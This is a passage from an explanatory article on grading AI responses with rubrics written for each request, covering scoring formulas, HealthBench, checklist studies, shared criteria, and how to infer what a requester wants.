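# Grading AI responses with rubrics written for each request

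## What a rubric written for one request is

A per-request rubric is a list of criteria written for a single request to an AI system, which a judge uses to grade the answers. Developers of large language models use these rubrics to compare models on open-ended work, where no answer key exists, and to train new ones. The best-known collection is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, also draws on ProfBench and PRBench, which cover professional work such as finance and law, and on the AI Consumer Index, which covers everyday tasks such as shopping and DIY.

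Rubrics come from education, where teachers and examiners use them to mark pupils' work. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They want the criteria to be independent of one another, so that a judge can check each one separately and another judge can repeat the check. Their definition also covers rubrics reused unchanged for thousands of requests. A per-request rubric is written for a single request, and most of its criteria would make no sense for another.

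A request is whatever a person gives the system, such as a question, an instruction, or a draft with a note attached. The requester is that person. The stated goal is what the requester says they want to achieve, in the request or in the text that comes with it. Intent is everything the requester wants from the answer, including what they left unsaid because it seemed obvious or because they were in a hurry.

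The rubric author, usually someone other than the requester, interprets that intent and writes criteria based on it. A criterion is a statement that a response either meets or does not meet. Most authors assign points to each criterion, positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. A list of criteria without points is a checklist. A judge, usually a language model but sometimes a person, decides whether the response meets each criterion. The judge makes only these decisions, and the score is calculated from them.

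### A worked example

A user might write, "On Friday I have to tell my team that our project is cancelled. Help me with what to say. Two of them joined last month."

The stated goal is to tell the team, and everything else is inference. The phrase "what to say" suggests that the requester will speak the words aloud, so length matters even though the requester sets no limit. The last sentence mentions two people who have only just arrived. It doesn't ask for anything, but people seldom include a detail like that for no reason, and the most likely reason is that these two will worry about what the news means for them. The requester gives no cause for the cancellation, so a response that supplies one has made it up, and the requester might read it out on Friday to people who know the real one.

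A rubric author who reads the request this way could write four criteria. The table applies them to two responses. Response A is a short speech that opens with the news, attributes the decision to budget cuts the requester never mentioned, and thanks everyone. Response B also opens with the news and includes a passage for the two people who joined last month, but it is several pages long.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
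|---|---|---|---|
| Says early that the project is cancelled | +10 | met | met |
| Speaks to the two newcomers' position | +6 | not met | met |
| Can be spoken in a few minutes | +4 | met | not met |
| Invents a reason for the cancellation | −8 | met | not met |

The wording of the last row confuses people because a response meets a criterion with negative points by committing the fault it describes. Evaluators have to explain this to model judges too. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instruct the judge to answer "true" on such a criterion only when the undesirable behaviour is present.

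### The score

The usual score is a fraction:

score = (points of all the criteria the response meets) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

The positive points total 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. Response A earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 and scores 6/20 = 0.30. Response B earns 10 + 6 = 16 and scores 16/20 = 0.80. The denominator excludes negative points, so a response that earns every positive point and no negative ones scores exactly 1. Scores can also fall below zero. A rambling response that does nothing except invent a reason scores −8/20 = −0.40.

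The points affect which response ranks higher. Response A meets three of the four statements and Response B only two, so a simple count would put A ahead. If the rubric's author rewrites the last criterion as "invents no reason" and drops the points, A passes two of the four items and B passes three. This restores the correct order, but the gap is 0.25 instead of 0.50. Some researchers still prefer checklists. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, leave out points because they want to know whether two rubrics cover the same concepts, not whether they give those concepts the same importance. The rubric's author has to judge that importance, because the request doesn't determine whether a criterion should be worth −8 or −6.

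HealthBench uses this formula with points between −10 and +10, and one of its cases shows how much the author's choices can move a score. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print it in an evaluation of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The criteria they show are:

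- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- gives specific dosing for the clotting factor (+8)

The assistant's response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the clinician to call anyone. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 on these four criteria, or −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25 = 0.68. This one omission lowers the score by 0.80 because the rubric counts it twice, once as a missing merit and once as a fault. The physician may have wanted that for an emergency, but it fits poorly with Han and colleagues' view that criteria should be independent.

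To grade a model over many requests, evaluators score each response as a fraction of its rubric's points and take the mean, so every request has equal weight however long its rubric is. Suppose a model earns 16 of 20 points on the cancelled project and 20 of 100 on a long legal question. The mean of 0.80 and 0.20 is 0.50. Pooling the points would instead give 36/120 = 0.30, because the legal rubric has five times as many points.

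The last step is to clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, but published descriptions of HealthBench differ on when to do this. Shi and colleagues, who say they follow the official protocol, let single scores go negative and clip only the mean. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues clips the score of each response. If a model scores −0.40 on one request and 0.80 on another, clipping the mean gives 0.20, while clipping each score gives 0.40 because the negative score counts as zero. Two HealthBench results are therefore comparable only if they were clipped at the same point.

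### The contrast with a general scale

A general scale is a fixed set of qualities that a judge applies to every request. For example, alongside HealthBench, Shi and colleagues use PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient queries. For every query, a model judge rates the response on the same harmfulness scale, from 1 (refuses or redirects to something safe) to 5 (goes along fully with the unsafe intent). Because a 2 means the same thing on every query, the share of safe responses is easy to report. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge's safe-or-unsafe labels 88.8% of the time. Harm is a fairly narrow quality to judge, though, and the five levels have quite concrete descriptions.

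Helpfulness is harder to define. Suppose a judge rates the two cancelled-project speeches from 1 to 5, where 5 is a response that fully serves the request and is clear and well organised. Both speeches open with the news and are polite and readable, but A leaves out the newcomers and B is too long. A reasonable judge could give each of them a 4. To mark A down, the judge would have to notice unprompted that the requester never gave a reason, and then decide that this matters more than B's length. A strong judge may well do that, but another may not, and the two 4s wouldn't show what the judge had weighed.

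Skalnes and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with two criteria for a health question. The specific one is "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for the user's weight of 50kg" and the general one is "include all relevant clinical facts". The judge has to know all the relevant facts to apply the general criterion, but only has to look for one fact to apply the specific criterion, because the rubric's writer has already worked out which fact matters.

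Moving this work from judge to author has two drawbacks. If the author has misread the requester, the judge grades every response against the misreading, and even a very good judge can't correct it. The scores also ignore whatever the author left off the list. Under the four criteria above, a brief, cruel speech that sneers at the newcomers' position could score 1.0 because it does address their position, whereas a judge with a general helpfulness scale would probably refuse to score it so highly.

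### Four steps from general to specific

Most evaluation methods use one of four arrangements, ranging from a judge with no guidance to a rubric written for one request, like the four criteria for the cancelled project.

Without a rubric, the judge sees the request and the responses and gives an overall verdict, either a number or a preference for one response.

With fixed qualities, the judge uses the same short list, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, for every request and may rate each quality separately. General scales fall into this category.

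An author can write one list of criteria for a group of similar requests. For requests about breaking bad news at work, the list might include "gives the news before the background" and "makes no promises the speaker may be unable to keep". Both criteria would apply to a lost client or an office closure as well as to the cancelled project, but neither could mention a detail specific to one request, such as two people who joined last month.

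With criteria for one request, the author can use every detail the requester supplied, as in the table above.

More specific rubrics take more writing. For a thousand requests, one list of fixed qualities is enough, a few dozen lists might do if the requests are grouped, and per-request rubrics would number a thousand. Skalnes and colleagues name this as the obstacle to scaling, because the experts' effort grows with the number of examples. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared human-written rubrics at several of these levels of specificity and found that question-specific ones were best at telling good answers from bad.

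The steps concern how many requests a rubric serves, which is separate from how finely it divides quality. Han and colleagues sort rubrics by fineness, from holistic (one overall judgement) through analytic (several dimensions, each with its own score) to atomic (single yes-or-no statements). An author can write a holistic five-point scale for one request alone, while "Include all relevant clinical facts" is atomic and entirely general. A list of yes-or-no items therefore doesn't show that anyone thought about the particular requester.

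### Origins in writing assessment

Examiners of school essays had a version of this argument decades before language models. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) traces two traditions. In holistic scoring, raters give the whole essay one mark, and the final score combines two or more independent marks. In analytic scoring, already popular in the first decades of the twentieth century, raters work through a checklist of criteria, each with its own scale. The criteria were general qualities. In a British study from around 1934, ten teachers marked one set of essays by impression and another set for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting.

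Stephen Wiseman, a British chief examiner, objected in 1949 that analytic marking often failed to rank the obviously best essay first, because the whole was more than the sum of its parts. His objection applies to any score that adds up separate judgements, including scores from per-request rubrics. It applies less strongly to them than to the schemes he knew, whose parts were unrelated to what a particular essay was meant to do.

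The closest predecessor of the per-request rubric is primary trait scoring, which the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the recurring US survey of pupils' achievement, adopted in the 1970s. Raters judge how well the writing does what its particular task demands. White and Venneman's *NAEP Scoring of Twelfth-Grade Informative Writing* gives the example of a task to write about whether you like adventure movies. An essay that never discusses adventure movies gets a lower score, however well it reads. A NAEP report on its scoring procedures also describes checking whether given content is present, which is similar to what a model judge does with a criterion today.

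Rexford Brown, NAEP's director of publications, made the case for the method in the *Journal of Basic Writing*'s issue *Evaluation* (1978). He wrote that holistic scoring only ranks papers against each other, so even the top papers may be bad. He argued that a carefully defined task implies certain demands, and a scoring guide can describe how well a paper meets them. Brown was defending his own organisation's system, and he conceded that the tasks were hard to define and the guides complicated. Becker (2010) later listed development time as the method's drawback.

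Applebee (2007), in *Issues in Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, describes NAEP's move from holistic rating to a primary trait guide for each prompt, and then to one rubric for each of three purposes of writing. In terms of the four steps, NAEP went to the specific end and then back to criteria for a group. White and Venneman report that by the 1998 assessment, all the persuasive topics had the same guide, and the traits raters looked for had shifted from the topic to the overall quality of the writing.

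Rubrics written for a single request returned in 2024 for grading language models, first as checklists. That year, *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook and colleagues) proposed having a language model generate the checklists. Han and colleagues class this work among rubrics that extract checkable constraints from the instruction. Expert-written rubrics with point-weighted criteria, including HealthBench, followed in 2025.

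Unlike most people who write rubrics for AI systems, NAEP's examiners controlled the assignment as well as the scoring guide. They could therefore follow Brown's advice that anyone who wants to evaluate an essay for certain characteristics should make sure the assignment asks for them. A user who types three sentences about a meeting on Friday doesn't have to list everything a good response needs, so whoever writes the criteria has to work out the rest.

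## Choosing between a rubric for one request and a general scale

Working out what each requester needs is slow, and it is worthwhile only if the resulting criteria grade answers better than a general scale. To test this, researchers need an independent judgment of which answers are good. Some take an expert's answer and assume that it is better than the alternatives. Others use the preferences or ratings of annotators who read the request but didn't make it. The requester's own judgment would be the best evidence of intent, since only the requester knows what they left unsaid. It is also the hardest to collect, because the requester has usually left by the time anyone grades the answers.

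### Four levels of detail on the same questions

For the comparison in *RubricRAG* that put question-specific rubrics first, Dhole and Agichtein took a subset of HealthBench's questions and gave model judges a good and a bad answer to each. The judges were models of several sizes from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open family. They graded the pairs in four ways:

- with no rubric, giving each answer a single score
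- on five fixed qualities (accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following)
- on 37 criteria that many of the questions share
- on the physicians' criteria for that one question

A judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the good answer higher. Judges consistently succeeded most often with criteria written for the specific question. They also did better with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric, but Dhole and Agichtein don't claim that the five fixed qualities were better than no rubric.

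One problem with coarse criteria was that judges often marked them as met by both answers, which produced ties. This happens partly because few scores are possible. If five yes-or-no qualities count equally, there are only six possible scores, so two competent answers will often get the same one.

A rubric written for one request can also account for who is asking. One HealthBench question comes from someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit, who wants to know what to do about complications. The physician's rubric takes off ten points for suggesting the McRoberts manoeuvre, a way of positioning the mother's legs to free a baby's shoulder, because a person in labour can't perform it on herself. A judge checking for accuracy would have no reason to object, since midwives do use the manoeuvre and it would be good advice for a midwife.

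A weakness of the test is that the way Dhole and Agichtein made the pairs favours the question-specific rubric. Physicians wrote the good answers. For the bad ones, the researchers gave a Qwen model the question with the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to write an answer that followed those criteria. Such an answer may well be fluent and medically sensible but miss what the question needed, a fault that question-specific criteria catch well and general qualities catch poorly. Two real models' answers to the same question may differ in other ways, such as tone or a factual slip, where the advantage could be smaller.

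The physicians' answers, which served as the good answers, averaged only 0.37 by the physicians' own criteria over 300 HealthBench questions, as Dhole and Agichtein acknowledge in a footnote.

Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test on their own sample of HealthBench questions. They used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, took the majority of three verdicts on each criterion, and scored each answer by the share of criteria it met. Under the expert rubrics, the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. The other 40% includes ties as well as cases where the bad answer won, but the result is still poor for rubrics that physicians wrote for those questions.

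Either the physicians' answers were worse than assumed or the degraded answers were better. Skalnes and colleagues think weak physician answers are a real problem, and they also found evidence that the degraded answers were better than assumed. They had a range of models degrade answers by the same method and measured how far the expert scores fell. Answers degraded by larger models typically lost about 10% of the expert criteria, and those degraded by smaller models lost about 20%. The biggest loss, from a single outlying model, was 37%. Many of the degraded answers must therefore have met nearly as many criteria as the ones they replaced.

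None of this reverses the ranking of the four levels, because Skalnes and colleagues didn't grade their pairs with coarser criteria, which might have done even worse. But it makes a win on such pairs less impressive. It also shows that the test is weak evidence about intent. Both the preferred answer and the criteria came from physicians, so agreement between them shows that experts read the question in a similar way, not which answer the person at the health post would have preferred, since nobody asked her.

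### Checklists for every question or only for some

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether a judge needs criteria at all, treating human verdicts as correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no checklists for each question in six ways, varying their length and detail. Eight models, from GPT-4o down to open models with about 7 billion parameters, then acted as judges on two tasks.

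In the first task, the judge picked the better of two answers. The 885 pairs came from LLMBar, a dataset for testing how well judges can tell which answer follows instructions better, where human annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In the second task, the judge rated single answers from 1 to 5. The 250 answers came from InFoBench, another dataset for testing instruction following, and three specialists in language processing had rated each one.

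Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when its verdicts are inconsistent. They had each judge compare each pair of responses ten times without a checklist. A seven-to-three vote counted as an inconsistency of three. The judge compared the pair again with a checklist only if the inconsistency reached a chosen threshold. For ratings, they used the spread of the ten scores instead.

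When judges compared pairs of responses, this selective use often beat both never using a checklist and always using one. The difference was statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. For six of the eight judges, using no checklist was the worst setting. When they rated responses, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. No checklist method was best for every judge on either task.

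The correlation between the specialists' ratings was only 0.353 on InFoBench's easier questions and 0.519 on the harder ones. When three people agree so little, a judge can hardly match their average closely, with or without a checklist. The null result on ratings is therefore weak evidence against checklists. The gains on pairs deserve more weight because annotators mostly agreed there.

However, the selective rule misses errors that a judge makes consistently. If a judge prefers the speech with the invented budget cuts ten times out of ten, the rule never triggers a checklist, and the invented reason goes unpenalized.

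Furuhashi and colleagues also tested which checklist items brought a judge closer to the human verdicts. They removed items one at a time and checked whether the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, moved towards the human average or away from it. On LLMBar, 53.5% of the items in helpful checklists were themselves helpful, and 42% of the items in harmful checklists were themselves harmful. Most harmful items had only a small effect.

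They then read a sample. About 60% of the helpful items restated a key element of the question, and about 30% checked something important that the question hadn't mentioned. The second group suggests that human raters also look past the literal request to the intent behind it, and that a model can sometimes guess what they will look for.

The harmful items are harder to explain because most of them looked fine. Furuhashi and colleagues reviewed them manually and judged over 85% usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same questions. They attribute the harm to inconsistent human evaluation, which fits the low correlations. But a careful rater could also know that a criterion is valid and give it little weight. One InFoBench task is to write a recommendation letter of around 250 words, and both the human-written and the generated checklist include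 the length. A rater who sees a warm, convincing letter of 330 words might still give it a 5. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the requester set the limit, so third-party ratings aren't enough to decide it.

### Criteria that many requests share

A model can write shared criteria without reference answers or expert rubrics. In *Generating and Refining Dynamic Evaluation Rubrics for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wang and Blanco (2026) have a model do this both for a whole dataset and for a single request, and they report results competitive with existing methods on four benchmarks. They assess rubrics by agreement with human judgements, so their results, like the checklist study's, measure how well criteria reproduce the preferences of people who grade answers.

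Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, started instead with criteria that physicians had already written. They noticed that many HealthBench criteria are versions of the same few principles. For example, one criterion might forbid inventing laboratory results and another might require the response to keep to the patient's reported details, but both prohibit making things up. The researchers took the criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as turning a clinician's jottings into a structured note, and used software to group them by meaning. People with medical expertise then corrected the groups, which produced 29 shared criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments and agreed on 95% of them.

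Some of the 29 criteria, such as following all the instructions, would suit almost any request. Others, such as providing a combination therapy, make sense only for certain patients. Combination therapy would be bad advice for most people with a headache. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model rate the relevance of every criterion to each conversation from 1 to 5 and keep those above a fixed threshold. In 83% of cases, its choices matched the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had applied, and this hardly changed when the researchers swapped the model or reworded the prompt.

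They tested the criteria by training models with them, both as the reward and as part of the prompt. They then graded the trained models with the physicians' criteria for each conversation. The table gives results on held-out health data tasks for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Criteria in training | Average number per conversation | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One general instruction to be helpful and follow instructions | 1 | 0.278 |
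| All 29 shared criteria | 29 | 0.051 |
| Criteria a model wrote for the conversation | 7.8 | 0.321 |
| Shared criteria selected for the conversation | 11.5 | 0.345 |

The second and fourth rows use the same list and differ only in selection. Without selection, the 29 criteria did much worse than a single vague instruction, probably because a small model was trying to satisfy a dozen or more demands irrelevant to the conversation. The full list hurt stronger models less, but they still did better with selection. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the criteria only in its prompt, scored 0.486 with all 29 and 0.597 with the selected ones. Once a model has selected the criteria, each conversation has its own list, about as long as the physicians' lists (which averaged 10.5 criteria), so the result is in effect a per-request rubric drawn from a shared list.

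According to Yang and colleagues, models trained on a shared list of 29 criteria were competitive with models trained on the physicians' own criteria. They contrast the several weeks two experts spent on the list with the 11 months 262 physicians spent on HealthBench. That comparison favors the shared list, because the two experts were condensing what the physicians had written. The list saves work later, because people can apply it to new conversations without hiring more physicians. It comes from one kind of medical task, however, and Yang and colleagues caution that it may not work for other health tasks or other fields.

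This study treats the physicians' per-request rubrics as the right answer, so it can show that shared criteria come close to them, but not that shared criteria serve requesters better. Yang and colleagues also tested their selected criteria on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different tasks and different expert criteria, and got the best results of the training methods they compared. This makes it less likely that the selected criteria only captured the habits of the people who wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but responses were still judged by what experts thought the requester needed.

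When GPT-5 had the selected criteria in its prompt, its score on the context-awareness part of HealthBench rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while its accuracy score rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. Several of the 29 criteria deal with missing information, and one is to ask for clarification when the task is underspecified. A shared criterion can reward a model for noticing that a requester left something out and asking about it, even though it can't include the missing information.

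### The choice in practice

The expert time needed per grade depends on how many answers are graded with each rubric. If an expert needs half an hour to write a rubric, 1,000 requests take 500 hours. A developer who grades a single answer to each request uses 30 minutes of expert time per grade, but if 20 models answer the same requests, that falls to a minute and a half. So expert rubrics make sense for a benchmark that many developers will use, or for training, where a model answers the same request many times. They make little sense for checking a live service, where each request arrives once and nobody has written criteria for it. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for having shared criteria. Judging also takes more work, since a judge that takes one criterion at a time has about twice as much to check with 10.5 criteria as with five fixed qualities.

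If the requests are all alike, writing a rubric for each one is mostly repetition. At a hospital that uses a model only to reformat clinical notes, rubric writers would write "doesn't add findings that aren't in the notes" hundreds of times, when a single list would do. With a wide mix of requests, a shared list has to be either vague, which leads to ties, or long, which means some criteria won't apply to a given request. Selecting criteria from the list for each request reduces the number that don't apply, but some selections will be wrong.

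High stakes are a reason to pay experts to write the rubric, since they can name the omission that would hurt someone. *RubricBench* (2026) also reports that model judges do better with human-written rubrics than with ones they write themselves. But expert rubrics can still be poor. *Rubricon* reviewed the quality of expert rubrics when choosing its datasets and left many datasets out. No author foresees every dangerous answer, so it is sensible to also grade responses on a general harm scale, like the one for PatientSafetyBench.

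The choice depends equally on how detailed the request is. A detailed request gives the rubric writer facts to base criteria on, such as a body weight of 50 kg or the arrival of two new colleagues last month. If someone types only "help me tell my team a project is cancelled", a rubric writer who produces ten specific criteria is mostly guessing, and each wrong guess takes points from good answers that guessed differently. A few general criteria are safer there, perhaps including one that rewards asking the requester a useful question.

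Some requests, at the other extreme, have one right answer. A rubric for the derivative of 2x² + 5x needs little more than the item "gives 4x + 5". Such requests may be a minority. Furuhashi and colleagues sorted a sample of 85 LLMBar questions and found that only 10 had answers that converge.

Most evaluators will do better by combining general criteria with ones written for the request than by using either alone. In the rubric for the cancelled project, "Invents a reason for the cancellation" applies the Health-SCORE rule against making things up to an office setting, and a shared list for bad news at work could supply two more criteria. Only the criterion about the two newcomers was specific to this requester, so an author with a good set of shared criteria could have written one line instead of four. An evaluator could save more work by using a general scale first and, following Furuhashi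 and colleagues, writing specific criteria only where the judge is uncertain, plus for a random sample of the rest to catch confident mistakes.

Adding shared criteria to a rubric written for one request reduces the weight of the specific ones. In the original rubric, the criterion about newcomers, the only one that came from reading this requester closely, is worth 6 of the 20 positive points, or 30%. If the evaluator adds ten shared criteria worth 5 points each, the total rises to 70 and that share falls to under 9%. A response could then ignore the newcomers and still score above 0.9. Reporting the shared and specific criteria as two separate scores avoids this.

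## Working out what the requester wants before writing criteria

The criteria specific to one request are also the ones most likely to rest on a guess. Before writing one, the author should be able to say what supports it. There are four possible answers:

- The requester stated it.
- The circumstances of the request imply it.
- Any good answer owes it, whoever is asking. Truth and safety are the main cases.
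- The author happens to like it.

A response shouldn't lose points just because it lacks something the rubric's author likes. The table shows this rule applied to the cancelled-project request, with a fifth criterion that an author might be tempted to include.

| Criterion | Support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Says early that the project is cancelled | stated | the requester has to tell the team this |
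| Speaks to the two newcomers' position | implied | two people joined last month |
| Can be spoken in a few minutes | implied | the requester wants help with what to say |
| Invents a reason for the cancellation (a fault) | owed by any good answer | the requester gives no reason |
| Recommends counselling | author's taste | none |

The request doesn't imply a criterion about recommending counselling. Nobody in it is in distress, and most good speeches for Friday wouldn't mention counselling, though the recommendation sounds kind and a judge could easily check for it. One way to test a criterion is to delete sentences from the request and see whether the criterion still makes sense. Without the sentence about the two people who joined last month, the criterion about newcomers has nothing to refer to. No deletion affects the counselling criterion, so it would belong only if every answer to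 any request should recommend counselling, which isn't the case. The request would imply it if the requester had written that a colleague broke down when the last project ended.

Including it would unfairly lower the score of Response B, the long speech that addresses the newcomers. At 4 points, it would raise the positive total from 20 to 24, so Response B would drop from 0.80 to 16/24, or 0.67.

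The evidence supports only part of some criteria. The requester stated the news but didn't ask for it to come early. Putting bad news early is common advice, and it's defensible because listeners can't skip ahead, but a requester may reasonably prefer to lead up to it. Likewise, a speech should be fairly short, but "a few minutes" is the rubric author's figure. It is safer to give few points to the part of a criterion that goes beyond the evidence.

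Rubric writers find it hard to spot their own tastes. For *RubricBench*, two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing any responses, so they couldn't base a criterion on a response they liked. A senior reviewer then kept the criteria the annotators agreed on and removed subjective or non-essential ones. This filters out one annotator's quirks but not preferences that both share.

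### Stated and implied requirements

Stated requirements are the easiest to find and usually the most important, but they don't cover everything. *EvalAgent* (2025), which compares ways of generating criteria, found that those taken directly from the instruction had the highest utility. The criteria people wrote varied more in how many words they shared with the instruction. *EvalAgent* takes this as support for the idea that people expect a good response to meet unstated requirements, but concedes that people may have just reworded the instruction in more general terms.

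*RubricBench* gives the example of a request for a walking tour for elderly people. The request doesn't mention rest breaks or accessible routes, but it implies both, because many older people tire sooner or find steps difficult. Similarly, a request to explain blockchain to grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon.

Both inferences depend on a generalisation about a group, which may not fit the people the request is about. Some grandparents, for example, are former programmers. *TREK* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning systems, bases its generalisations on documented evidence of travellers' preferences. If a request says the trip is for elderly travellers, the software checks whether the plan books places with facilities such as ramps, lifts and accessible rooms.

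*TREK* doesn't test whether a system can work from an indirect description of a traveller's needs, such as a mention of a grandmother who struggles with stairs. Such descriptions are harder for software to interpret, but they give a rubric author better evidence because they describe the actual traveller. In this case, the author can require step-free routes with some confidence and has less reason to require, say, large-print menus.

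A requirement may also depend on circumstances that the request doesn't mention. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests AI agents on users' unstated requirements, gives the example of a user with a medical appointment who tells an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb. Silencing every call follows the instruction, but the user may need emergency contacts to get through. A rubric author can write that criterion only if the evaluator mentions the appointment along with the request.

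### The requester's own explanation

The best evidence of what someone wants is their own explanation of why they asked. Few requests to AI systems include one, but posts on question-and-answer forums often do. On Stack Exchange, a network of such forums, the asker writes a short question as the title and explains the situation in the text below. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) is a benchmark based on this format. The model under test is given the title and, in some runs, the asker's earlier posts. It must answer without the explanation, which is used to write the grading criteria.

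To find out what each asker wanted, Salemi and Zamani used a language model, which was Gemini 1.5 Pro for the test questions. The model first discarded questions whose answer would be the same for anyone. It then read the asker's explanation of each remaining question and decided whether it specified what an answer should address. If so, the model listed these aspects, cited the evidence for each in the text and said why it mattered. Salemi and Zamani dropped the questions whose explanations specified no aspects. The remaining test questions had about five aspects each.

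Suppose someone asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive, and explains that they travel for two weeks every month, have a tiny fridge and killed their last starter by freezing it. A model could extract three aspects from this request: the absences, the lack of space and the failed freezing. A judge rates from 0 to 2 how well the response addresses each aspect, and the software halves the ratings and averages them. A response rated 2 on the absences, 1 on the space and 0 on the freezing scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

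Annotators read 100 of the explanations and rated the extracted aspects 4.9 out of 5 on average for how well they reflected what the asker had written. Extraction is relatively easy here because the askers had already put their needs into words.

Salemi and Zamani also compared scoring by aspect with giving each answer one overall score. Annotators read 100 explanations, each with two answers, and chose the answer that served the asker better. The aspect scores favoured the same answer in 73% of cases, compared with 58% for the overall scores. The judge had the asker's explanation both times, so the improvement came from breaking the need into parts. This is fairer evidence for specific criteria than the HealthBench pairs with deliberately degraded answers, because both answers were genuine attempts. But the sample is small, and the result depends on a capable judge. With a judge of 0.5 billion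 parameters instead of 32 billion, agreement fell to 48% and the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.94, so the small judge was accepting nearly everything.

The annotators weren't the askers either. Salemi and Zamani consider it impractical to get the same person's feedback for every study. *Pathways of Thoughts* (Salemi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since used the benchmark to test a new way of personalising answers. The method raised the aspect scores, and human evaluators preferred its answers in 66% of cases, against 19% for the best existing method. This suggests that higher scores go with answers people find better, though these evaluators weren't the askers either.

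The method uses the asker's own words but assumes that askers list everything they need, and Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that people forget things or don't know what to expect. The score measures only how many of the stated needs a response covers. It doesn't penalize excessive length, and it includes truth and safety as separate aspects only if the asker mentions them. The benchmark also leaves out people who explain themselves poorly, because their posts contained too little information for the extractor.

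When the explanation is hidden, the model has to anticipate needs from a title of about a dozen words, so a low score may only mean that the title contained too little information. Earlier posts help some models. They raised the average score of Google's Gemma 2 (the 9-billion-parameter version) from 0.33 to 0.40, but GPT-4o mini's only from 0.468 to 0.471. When a requester includes the explanation in the request, as people often do with AI systems, the model should see it too, so that the rubric tests whether the model used it.

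If the requester hasn't explained what they want, the rubric author can draw on their other writing. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, point out that outside annotators have no direct access to a user's preferences. Their method has a model propose criteria from a user's past texts and check each criterion against those texts. A criterion stays only if the share of texts that meet it reaches a threshold, which can be as high as 100%. For example, "opens with a joke" would be dropped if only two of the user's ten texts opened that way.

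This is a useful check on the author's taste, but a criterion like "uses correct grammar" would pass it for most people and reveal nothing about any of them. Qiu and colleagues therefore also train the model to propose criteria that separate the user's own writing from models' imitations of it. Even these criteria only describe how someone writes, and the person who has to announce the cancellation may want help because their usual style wouldn't suit Friday's meeting.

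### Narratives in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have written down people's needs in a similar way since 1992, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). A TREC topic traditionally has a title to enter into the search engine, a description of what the searcher has in mind, and a narrative explaining which documents count as relevant.

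UMBC's *Test Collections* lecture slides reproduce a topic titled "Falkland petroleum exploration". According to the topic's narrative, documents that discuss petroleum exploration in the South Atlantic near the Falkland Islands are relevant, and documents about exploration in continental South America are not. A judge who saw only the title might well have accepted some of the latter.

The narrative doesn't explain why the searcher wants the information. According to NIST's *Topic Creation*, the organisers of the seventh and eighth conferences restricted narratives to what makes a document relevant. This makes judging more uniform, but when the rules don't cover a document, a judge can't use the searcher's purpose to decide. An oil company would probably want an article about the environmental risks of drilling there, but a geology student might not. Stack Exchange explanations are messier,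 but they often include the motive.

The searcher also does not always write the narrative. NIST's *Web Ad Hoc Task* describes a later web search task in which assessors started from queries that people had typed into MSN Search. They kept each query as the title, correcting only the spelling, and wrote the rest from their own interpretation. Most rubric authors, like these assessors, have to interpret a request that someone else wrote.

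*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this written account helps a model judge relevance. It reports agreement with human assessors as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the Robust04 collection, an open OpenAI model reached a kappa of 0.56 when given the complete human-written topics. When a model wrote the topics from the queries alone, kappa was 0.31. Adding three examples each of documents the assessors had accepted and rejected raised it to 0.44.

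Two other collections contain queries from the logs of the Bing search engine, and nobody recorded what those searchers wanted. With the bare queries, the judge's agreement was 0.41 and 0.39. Topics that a model had expanded from the queries alone did no better, at 0.37 and 0.40. Giving the judge one accepted and one rejected document per query raised agreement to 0.46 and 0.45. A model or a human author can expand a short request into a detailed statement of need without learning anything about the person who made it. The example documents helped because they gave the judge new information, though it was about the assessors' views and not the searchers' needs.

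Detailed topics made the judges stricter, even when a model wrote the topics. On one of the Bing collections, four model judges rated 71% of the documents relevant when they had only the queries and 60% when they had full topics. The human assessors rated 44% relevant.

### Requests that leave out something decisive

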